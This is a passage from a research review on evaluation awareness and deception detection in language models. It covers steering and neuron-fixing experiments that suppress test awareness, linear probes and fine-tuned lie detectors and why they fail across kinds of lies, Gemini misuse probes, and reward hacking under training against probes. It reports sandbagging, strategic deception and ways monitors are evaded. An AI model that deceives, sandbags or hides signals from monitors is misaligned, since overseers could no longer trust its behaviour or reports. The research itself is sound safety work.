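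Blackmail, sabotage and framing stayed near zero, even where spoken awareness fell substantially. This is some evidence against a large hidden tendency towards those behaviours, but its strength depends on how well the suppression worked. To check this, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in text on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated the spoken remarks and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high.

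That measure is designed to be sensitive, so it probably overstates how much awareness remained. If the tool wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, checking 50 tokens per transcript would mark 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of unaware transcripts as aware. The reduction is therefore more informative than the remaining rate.

Anthropic inhibited three vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview: one for recognizing a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. All three interventions moderately increased misaligned behaviour compared with neutral controls. Cooperation with misuse rose most. Deception rose slightly because of small changes in the ratings, and even with steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without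 steering. This comparison favours the two older models, because their own awareness of being tested may have improved their scores.

The controls in these experiments show that not every push of the same size does as much harm, but they cannot rule out a specific overlap between the test vector and refusal. A vector about trains is unlikely to affect the representations a model uses for dangerous requests, but a vector about tests, monitoring or simulated conversations could easily do so. The main increase was in cooperation with misuse, which is also suspicious because vectors for unrelated traits can weaken resistance to harmful requests. A stronger control would be a vector for another safety-related subject, chosen to overlap with refusal about as much as the test vector does.

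In both Opus models, inhibiting either test awareness or refusal had no significant effect on accuracy in two practical biology tasks. A model might deliberately underperform on dangerous subjects when it suspects a test, but if that had been lowering the scores, inhibiting test awareness should have raised them. Damage from the intervention would have lowered them, so the two effects are harder to confuse here, although they could in principle have cancelled out.

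The issue persists in later models. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic again found that suppressing test awareness had a modest overall effect, though it increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words. Awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced test awareness much more than earlier models did, but has found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

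### Fixing thousands of neurons at their averages

Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons behind the remarks instead of a single direction. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, and three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a suspicion such as "this may be a test" often appears in the text. For QwQ-32B the procedure was:

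1. Run the model five times on each of 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test for models that use tools. A second model then identifies sentences in the reasoning that clearly suspect a test.
2. For each neuron, compute its average activation over the tokens of those sentences, μ_test, and over the other reasoning tokens in the same transcripts, μ_other.
3. Calculate d = (μ_test − μ_other) / s, where s is the neuron's standard deviation, pooled over the two sets of tokens.
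4. Rank all 1,769,472 neurons by the size of d, ignoring its sign, and select the top N.
5. Fix each selected neuron at μ_other while the model reads the request, reasons, and answers.

For example, a neuron whose activation averages 1.4 in sentences about tests and 0.2 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has d = 1.5. The intervention holds its activation at 0.2 throughout. The neuron still makes its usual contribution to the residual stream, but its activation no longer rises in sentences about tests. Because the ranking ignores the sign of d, it also finds neurons that are less active in those sentences.

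The signal was widely spread. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in QwQ-32B, 58% were in a band of 21 middle and later layers, but no layer contained more than 47. Spoken awareness originally appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the set of harmful requests. Fixing 5,000 neurons, under 0.3% of the total, reduced it to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

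Fixing the neurons also reduced awareness on tests that were not used to select them. On EvalAwareBench, which can add eight cues that reveal a test, fixing 1,000 neurons reduced awareness in QwQ-32B's reasoning from 18.7% to 2.7%. General ability changed little. With 30,000 neurons fixed, the model's accuracy went from 66.0% to 67.3% on difficult science questions and from 84.0% to 83.9% on mathematics. These figures come from only 100 questions per test and two runs, so they don't rule out a loss of a few points.

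#### Was the awareness gone?

The selection method compares sentences that mention tests with sentences that mostly don't, so it could find neurons that produce the word "test". Intervening on those neurons could remove the vocabulary without removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Feng and colleagues examined 20 neurons with extreme scores and found that nine strongly promoted words such as "test" and "testing". One of the others promoted "refuse" and "avoid". With 30,000 neurons fixed, the share of AgentHarm runs containing "testing" fell from 13.9% to 0.2%, while "instructions" remained common.

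The researchers therefore used a separate dataset to build a probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered that a text came from testing and when it answered that a text came from deployment. The probe distinguished the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.814, which is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 120 texts. They then fed the model its own earlier sentences about tests, with and without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's reading by 4.09 units, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. The wording was identical each time, so the intervention had changed more than vocabulary.

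The evidence is weaker for the moment before the model starts to reason. On the requests alone, fixing the selected neurons lowered the probe's reading by 1.98 units, while fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons at once. The researchers also used the same probe throughout and didn't train a new one on the altered activations. Fixing the neurons weakened one signal of unspoken awareness but may have left others that the model could still use.

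#### Comparison with steering

Feng and colleagues also steered QwQ-32B with a vector made using Hua and colleagues' method. The table compares this steering with fixing enough neurons to reduce refusal by a similar amount. SorryBench is a set of 440 unsafe requests.

| Intervention | AgentHarm: refusal | AgentHarm: spoken awareness | SorryBench: refusal | SorryBench: spoken awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
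| None | 31.0% | 14.0% | 59.4% | 9.2% |
| Steering vector | 23.1% | 11.0% | 51.7% | 3.5% |
| Neurons fixed at averages | 22.3% | 1.5% | 50.4% | 0.0% |

(The last row uses 10,000 neurons for AgentHarm and 20,000 for SorryBench.)

On AgentHarm, steering reduced refusals by a quarter, but the model still mentioned being tested nearly as often as before, and the small drop could be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at refusals might conclude that the vector had exposed a less safe model by suppressing its awareness of being tested.

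Steering can be more effective than this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which a different vector lowered spoken awareness in the same model from 17.8% to 0.8%. The poor result on AgentHarm is probably due more to the vector used there, or how the researchers applied it, than to steering in general.

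### Where the lost refusals came from

Fixing the neurons could reduce refusal in three ways. The model no longer writes that it suspects a test, so its answer cannot build on that statement. Its unspoken awareness of the test may also weaken. Finally, the neurons may themselves push the residual stream towards refusal, in which case fixing them removes that push.

Feng and colleagues tested whether removing QwQ-32B's remarks about being tested was enough to explain the loss of refusals. They selected SorryBench requests on which the model's output contained no such remarks, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Removing remarks can't have caused this drop, because there were none to remove.

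They then isolated the push towards refusal. In each layer they took r, the difference of means between requests that the model refused and requests it answered, scaled to length one. If o is the layer's original MLP output and Δ is the change caused by fixing the neurons, the modified intervention produces

u = o + Δ − (Δ·r)r

The modified intervention removes the part of the change Δ that lies along the refusal direction r and keeps the rest. For example, if r = (1, 0) and Δ = (−3, 2), the ordinary intervention lowers the output along r by 3. The modified one changes the output by (0, 2), which leaves the output along r unchanged. On AgentHarm, both versions suppressed the model's stated awareness of being tested to a similar degree.

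With 10,000 neurons fixed, refusal on SorryBench fell from 59.7% to 54.0%. Preserving the refusal component brought it back to 57.3%, which recovers 3.3 of the 5.7 lost points. The researchers divided up the rest according to whether the untreated model had mentioned a test:

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal (points) | Missing text about tests | Unspoken awareness and other changes | Push towards refusal |
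|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% | 47% | 48% |

The shares are uncertain. With 20,000 neurons, the 95% interval for the last column runs from 31% to 64%, and with 5,000 it covers nearly the whole range. The share for missing text is small partly because QwQ-32B rarely mentioned tests on SorryBench, and it could be larger in a model that mentions them in half of its answers. Feng and colleagues did this analysis only for QwQ-32B.

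The column for unspoken awareness is an upper limit because it also includes every other internal change, including damage to refusal along directions other than r. Refusal has several directions, so preserving r may have protected only part of it.

The neurons' output weights support the idea of a shared mechanism. Feng and colleagues called a neuron strongly aligned if its output lay closer to the refusal direction than that of 99.9% of neurons in its layer. These were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common in the selected sets as in random ones. But only 111 of the 30,000 were strongly aligned, so most of the neurons that distinguished talk of tests had no special connection to refusal.

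The push towards refusal could count either as damage or as revealed conduct, which is the natural reading of the other two routes. If a neuron is activated by the model's test awareness and makes refusal more likely, the push is how awareness improves behaviour, and it would be absent in deployment whenever that awareness was absent. But the neuron may instead respond to any dangerous request, and such requests may often happen to look like tests. In that case the push would also be present in deployment, and removing it would damage the model's ordinary safety. The experiment shows where the lost refusals came from, but it cannot distinguish between these cases because it does not measure what activates the neurons on real requests.

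This matters because Feng and colleagues propose correcting safety scores for test awareness while preserving the refusal component. If the push depends on suspecting a test, preserving it keeps part of the inflated score. A cautious evaluator could report both figures, 54.0% and 57.3% in the example above, alongside the original 59.7%. These would not be strict limits, since some awareness may have survived and some damage may lie outside the preserved direction.

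Fixing fewer neurons also limits the damage. On AgentHarm, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced the model's remarks about being tested and left refusal close to its original level. Few remarks were left for larger sets to remove, but refusal kept falling. On SorryBench requests where the model made no such remarks, refusal fell by 0.1 points with 1,000 neurons and by 10.1 points with 30,000. An evaluator who only wants to stop the remarks should therefore use the smallest set that works.

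### Several kinds of awareness

These interventions also assume that test awareness is one thing. Nayan and colleagues checked this in 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared six measures, including how well a model identifies transcripts of tests, how clearly a probe distinguishes testing from deployment, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes the model's compliance. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. Models better at identifying tests were less affected by framing, with a correlation of −0.79.

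Models' ability to identify tests correlated at only −0.11 with the strength of the internal signal. Many of the models performed close to chance, which tends to weaken correlations. With about 35 models, a correlation also has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, so moderate correlations could have gone undetected. Still, the results give little support for substituting one measure for another.

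The measures diverge partly because a model can recognize the format of a benchmark without recognizing its purpose. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated the two, the AUROC of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A model can also fail to identify a test even though its activations contain the information. Rewording test questions lowered the same model's accuracy at recognizing tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

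A steering vector may therefore suppress the model's representation of a benchmark's format, its habit of mentioning tests, or an internal distinction between tests and real use that it rarely puts into words. This may be why only one of Anthropic's four vectors had a clear effect on Opus 4.6, although all four contrasted a test or a fiction with something real. If the model mentions being tested less often after steering, this shows only that steering changed what it says.

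The direction of the effect on safety can also differ between models. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while random vectors had no such effect. Steering towards deployment made the model safer and steering towards evaluation made it less safe, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found in QwQ-32B. With prompts, a statement that the situation was real and a warning that a grader would assess the answer each reduced compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 6 points, on average over 35 models. Suppressing test awareness therefore doesn't reliably make models less safe, because the same concept seems to have the opposite effect in some of them.

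A better way to tell whether suppression reveals hidden conduct or damages safety directly would be to apply it where the model has little awareness of being tested. In 465 transcripts of real coding work with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in only about 0.3% of the model's turns and no spoken awareness. If suppression also made the model refuse fewer genuine harmful requests when it showed no sign of suspecting a test, the intervention would be damaging safety directly. If refusals fell only where the model suspected a test, that would favour the hidden-conduct explanation. However, coding transcripts contain few harmful requests, and the real requests that matter most may be the ones most likely to look like tests.

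## Detecting deception from a model's activations

A developer can monitor a model's activations for signs of deception instead of changing them. Monitoring doesn't damage the model's other abilities, but a monitor can miss deception or flag honest answers. Existing detectors often make few of these errors on the kind of deception they were built for but many on other kinds. Researchers disagree about why. The detectors' training data may have been too narrow, or the word "deception" may cover several things that a model represents separately.

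### How a deception probe works

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal. They trained the probe as follows:

1. Insert the same true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's answer in two conversations. In one, the user has asked the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a dishonest one.
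2. Collect the activations at layer 22 of 80 for every token of the statement except the last five.
3. Rescale each coordinate to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fit a logistic regression that tells the two conversations apart. Its weights w are the probe.
4. Score a new response of n tokens by the average s = (w·x₁ + … + w·x_n)/n.

The training set contains no lies. The statements are worded the same in both conversations, and without its last five tokens a statement could still turn out true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model, which is ideally an intention to deceive.

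The researchers tested the probe in four situations where Llama sometimes deceived. In the first, it played a human with a reason to lie. In the second, it played a stock trader that had used inside information and had to report on the trade. In the third, the trader had to answer its manager's direct question about the trade. The fourth tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, with a system prompt that told the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.964, 0.999, 0.974 and 0.983.

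A working monitor also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set it so that the probe flagged 1% of responses to ordinary instructions unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is impressive, but a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy system. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them, it also flags about 10,000 honest ones.

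In conversations where honesty is at issue, the false alarm rate would be higher than 1%. Honest responses in the four test situations also scored well above ordinary chat, often above the threshold. The probe seems to respond to situations that involve deception, as well as to deception by the model itself.

The catch rate was also sensitive to the layer used. Reading the activations two layers later cut it to nearly zero on both insider trading datasets, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive trading responses fairly well. Both can happen because AUROC depends only on how responses rank within one dataset. If all the trading scores fall by the same amount relative to ordinary chat, their order stays the same but they can all drop below the threshold.

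Some of the probe's errors had clear causes. An employee's honest confession that he had exaggerated his role in a project scored as high as the most suspicious ordinary responses, perhaps because the probe also tracks something like morality. A student's lie about a family emergency scored just under the threshold because the probe scored the apology around it as honest, which lowered the average.

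Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that such probes were promising but not yet a robust defence. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading only the transcripts. The deception was mostly obvious to a reader, so these tests can't show whether a probe would catch deception that isn't evident in the text.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An August 2026 replication reused three of these datasets on five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset (roleplay, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested on the other two, for 30 tests in total. Average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

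Probes trained on roleplay did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually rated deceptive responses as more honest than honest ones. Reversing the scores would give respectable results, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to do that. The results don't refute the original ones, because the small models were reading text written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the datasets differ in format, with free dialogue in one and multiple-choice answers in another. But they do show that a probe's high score on one dataset is weak evidence that it will score well on another.

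Such failures are common. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers six scenarios, from plain lies to strategic omissions. In its tests, detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, later ran its own probes on a broad collection of datasets. Every probe did very well on at least one dataset but worse than chance on another.

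More flexible detectors have a similar problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic on *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, in which they fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to classify transcripts by whether they contained a lie. Such a detector can use all of the model's layers, and its weights change during training, whereas a probe only reads a fixed model.

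Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, in which models denied abilities they had (sandbagging), flattered users or contradicted facts they had stated correctly under neutral questioning. They trained detectors on half the lie types and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. A detector trained on one kind of sandbagging transferred well to another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

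A detector can even learn something unrelated to lying, such as which model wrote the text. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where they tested a detector that reads embeddings of a model's text instead of its activations. It caught 89% of sandbagging in a test that mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

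#### Judges that only read the text

In the July contest, language models that read the transcripts did much better than probes. EleutherAI's best entry without access to activations had an average AUROC of 0.926, while the organizers' probes averaged 0.57 to 0.64. Adding internal signals raised EleutherAI's score to 0.945. But most of the lies contradicted well-known facts, so a language model could check them against what it learned in training.

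EleutherAI tested three judge models on 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always gave the same apology for not knowing the answer. In half of them Gemma did know, since it had answered correctly five times out of five when the question was asked on its own. The judges could still tell the halves apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82, was whether the small judge model Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself.

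Language models tend to know similar things because they learn from similar texts, so a model acting as a judge can guess what another model knows. This does not help when a model lies about something only it could know, such as its own goals. A judge that is good at catching factual lies therefore cannot replace a detector that reads activations, even though the judge currently scores higher.

### The case against a single deception direction

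Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried to find out why probes fail. He tested four hypotheses about what a deception probe reads:

- a single linear direction
- a subspace of several dimensions
- a cone, like those found for refusal
- a stand-in for entropy, meaning the model's uncertainty about the next token

The experiments used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and a linear probe read the activation at the last token of the answer.

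Contrary to the entropy hypothesis, the probes weren't simply detecting uncertainty. The correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

For the single direction, Kumar used principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. He kept only the first k components and fitted a linear probe to them. Kumar's AUROCs were:

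| What the probe could use | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| First five components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| First 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Whole activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Kumar rejected the single-direction hypothesis because the first principal component did so poorly. But a linear probe on the whole activation, which scored at least 0.998, also uses a single direction, because it computes w·x. The probes on five or 50 components do too, because a weighted sum of components is another vector. The table shows that the direction of greatest variance isn't the deception direction, which is unsurprising because principal components are chosen without using the labels.

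A probe restricted to the first principal component can miss deception even when another direction detects it almost perfectly. Suppose one coordinate of an activation depends on the topic of the conversation and has a standard deviation of 10. A second coordinate averages 4 higher in deceptive answers, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second coordinate alone gives an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or 0.998. But its overall standard deviation is only about 2.2, so the first principal component is the topic coordinate, and a probe restricted to it performs at chance.

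Failed transfer between domains is better evidence against a single direction for all deception. If one existed, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions should also work on roleplay. Kumar required an AUROC of at least 0.90 across domains, and the probes fell well short. Reading from the wrong layer could also cause this failure, so he retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new domain. Transfer got slightly worse, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained in the two largest models.

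Even so, failed transfer doesn't prove that the domains have nothing in common, because a probe uses whatever predicts the labels in its training data. Suppose deception always raises one coordinate by 2. In roleplay it also raises a second coordinate by 3, perhaps because liars in that dataset give longer answers, while in sandbagging it lowers the second coordinate by 3. Both coordinates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The results would be:

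| Probe | AUROC on roleplay | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplay | 0.995 | 0.163 |
| Shared coordinate only | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The probe trained on roleplay gives the second coordinate more weight than the first, so its ranking reverses on sandbagging, even though another direction would work on both datasets. Training on equal amounts of both would cancel the second coordinate's average effect and leave the first coordinate's effect, which the datasets share. Reversed scores like those in the August replication therefore don't rule out a common signal that the probe didn't learn.

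### A shared signal, or several kinds of deception

Kumar's results on writing style fit this explanation. He had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet and formal academic. Probes trained on neutral answers fell to an average AUROC of 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion one. When he added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, AUROC recovered to 0.979 and 0.983. The larger model's worse result had come from narrow training data, and its size did not prevent detection.

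This recovery is encouraging for anyone building a monitor, because varied styles are easy to produce. But only the style was new to the probe, not the kind of lie. When Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on several kinds of lie, the detectors didn't get better at catching new kinds. Varied data seems to help a detector ignore features unrelated to deception, but it is much less clear that it teaches the detector what different kinds of deception have in common.

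#### Choosing the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a common signal more directly. They trained probes on the roleplay data with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other tasks. The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on the trading report, 0.874 on the follow-up question and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They then split the roleplay activations into 100 principal components and built a subset for each test by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the result on that test. The probe's weights still came only from roleplay. With 8 to 15 components on average, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Using the same number of components with the greatest variance did much worse on both, which is further evidence that variance is a poor guide to which components help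 detect deception. The components that the ordinary roleplay probe weighted most heavily didn't transfer well either.

These scores are upper bounds, because the search needed labelled examples from each test. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the eight roleplay responses at each end of every component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would carry over to other situations. The 19 components that got the top rating in two runs scored 0.881 on the trading report, which was most of the possible gain, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

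So roleplay data contains directions that work elsewhere, but it is less certain that the same directions work everywhere. Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset and got sets of 13, 7 and 14 components. Only five components appeared in more than one set, and random sets of those sizes would share three or four on average. This gives little support to the idea of one deception subspace, although the overlap may understate what the sets have in common, since different components can carry similar information.

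#### A probe for each kind

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar difficulties. They used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method but varied the pair of instructions used in training. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer, training facts and choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. Instructions explained nearly the same share on Llama-3.3-70B.

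They wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, several from *Liars' Bench*:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

On lies about known facts, the original probe scored 0.374 and one trained with instructions about pressure scored 0.697. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. These matches between probes and types of deception make intuitive sense, which supports the view that probes can detect particular kinds of deceptive intent.

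The last row of the table is too favourable, however, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the specialized probe for each dataset after seeing the results on it. The best of 23 candidates will usually beat the original probe a little by luck alone. In further tests on synthetic data, specialized probes often did better than the original even when the researchers chose them in advance. A developer could run several such probes at once, because each takes very little compute, though every additional probe adds false alarms.

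#### Misleading with the truth

Some deception involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

Berger wrote a lie, an honest answer and a true but misleading answer to each of 97 factual questions. Two of three small open models could pick the misleading answer when told to deceive without lying and shown two examples. He then trained probes to separate true from false statements, and checked how often they flagged each kind of answer. The ranges cover all three models:

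| Probe's training data | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated statements | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| Statements as answers to questions | 65–84% | 64–83% | 5–19% |

Training the probes on short dialogues narrowed the gap considerably and reduced false alarms on honest answers, which supports using better training data. The second set of probes may still not have detected an intention to mislead. Berger's misleading answers also tend to avoid the question, and a probe could flag them for that reason.

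Detectors trained on some kinds of lies usually detect others a little better than chance, and better data or a better choice of components can improve this, so different kinds of deception probably share some signal. But the shared signal is much weaker than the signals specific to each kind, and no one has yet found a direction that works reliably across all of them. For now, a developer worried about one kind of deception is safer using a probe specialized for it.

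### What counts as deception

The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers can't be sure which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this the main obstacle to progress. Chughtai had also worked on the probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They describe three problems:

- Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum.
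- Many datasets ask a model to play a deceptive character, and the model may simply be following instructions in a story.
- A prompt can change what a model believes. If a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, it may be sincere both times.

Identifying strategic deception requires varying the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour depends on what its target believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that screened loan applications and learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically. It did so without mentioning nationality, because a monitor would have penalized such mentions. The model might have been planning to evade the monitor, or it might have picked up a writing habit that happened to earn rewards. These two cases need different labels, even though the finished text looks the same in both.

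Uncertain labels also affect the results above. In Kumar's main dataset, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had been told to lie but didn't. His probes may therefore have detected the instruction to lie rather than deception. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples, about a quarter of the labels changed. *Liars' Bench* counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, so its lies include one that would fool nobody, in which the model first says that Ankara is in Turkey, then announces a deceptive answer and places the city in Luxembourg.

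If the examples labelled "deceptive" are a mixture of reflexive answers, fiction, instruction-following and lies, a probe could fail to transfer even if the model had one clean representation of strategic deception. A probe could also pass every current test by detecting roleplay. Results on these datasets are weak evidence about the case that worries safety researchers most, a capable model that deceives its developers on its own initiative.

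In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to obtain better examples of deception. They trained 13 models to conceal something, such as what the model knew about a user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to verify that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For comparison, they prompted 31 open models to lie. All four detectors they tried on these prompted lies worked better on more capable models.

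Models trained to lie were much harder to catch than models prompted to lie. For detectors that read activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.52. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Training a model to lie may change what a detector has to look for. This is a serious limitation because a dangerous model would more likely have learned to deceive in training than from a prompt.

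There is still a good argument that deception should leave some internal trace. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that a model that lies only when it won't be caught has to keep track of the truth, its story and who might check. This is plausible for strategic deception but much less so for reflexive deception. However, it implies only that the information exists, perhaps spread over many directions and in a different form for each lie. The paper acknowledges that generalization is under-explored and may be harder for probes than for language models.

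### Monitors in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google already uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. Misuse by the user is an easier concept to probe for than deception by the model, because a person can usually label an example by reading the request. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, and a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model that reads every request.

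Transfer was a problem here too, especially from short inputs to long ones. Training directly on long inputs took over ten times the resources, so the researchers wanted probes that could be trained on short inputs and still work on long ones. Averaging scores over tokens works badly for this. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and 50 harmless ones score −1, the average is 1.5. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear among 9,950 harmless ones, the average drops to −0.975, below a threshold of zero. Averaging is also why the student's lie in the roleplay data went undetected.

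Google's researchers therefore replaced averages with maxima. A small network first transforms the activation at each token j into a vector yⱼ. The probe then computes

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

where each vₕ is a learned direction. For each direction, only the highest-scoring token counts, however long the input. A maximum can also pick up one stray token, and a long input contains more of them. Another version of the probe takes weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of those.

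The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when prompted to do the same job. A combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and passes the other requests to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the error rate was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the margin of error was wide. The new designs solved much of the problem with length, but broad generalization also required varied training data. The designs did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

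A probe for cyberattacks is designed to detect only what its developers have named and labelled. Anthropic's tools for describing activations in words don't need labelled examples of each kind of deception, so they could in principle reveal a kind that nobody had anticipated, though their descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic has also used these tools to look for unspoken test awareness, and reports that such tools make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

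## Training a model against a deception detector

Developers can also use a deception probe to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the developer lowers the reward whenever the probe detects deception, deceptive attempts should become rarer. This method changes only the reward, whereas preventative steering changes the activations during training. The developer doesn't have to predict how the model might cheat.

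Training against a probe can fail because the reward depends on the probe's score, which can drop while the model continues to deceive. Suppose deception raises two coordinates of an activation by 2 each, and the probe reads only the first. If training removes the signal in the first coordinate, the score drops to the level of an honest answer. But the second coordinate still represents deception, and the model may deceive as often as before without the probe detecting it.

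### A coding task in which cheating pays

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in practice in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Earlier studies had directly rewarded models for harmful output. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted cheating to arise by itself, so they gave models short Python exercises, each with a visible test, and rewarded any program that passed. They used hidden tests to check whether the program really solved the problem.

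In one exercise, the task is to write a program that computes the sum of the cubes of the first n odd numbers. The test checks that the program returns 28 for n = 2. The correct formula is n²(2n² − 1), but a program that always returns 28 also passes, even though the answer for n = 3 is 153. Reward hacking means exploiting a gap like this between the reward and the intended task.

The researchers trained their probes on chat rather than code. In each training conversation, the model made a statement, such as that the sky is blue or that it is green. The researchers then added a question asking whether the model had answered truthfully and the reply "Yes". A linear probe learned to tell from the activation at "Yes" whether that reply was true or a lie. One training set contained simple facts, and another combined several existing deception datasets. The probes separated honest programs from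 cheating ones well, although deception probes often fail on unfamiliar material.

The training objective had three parts:

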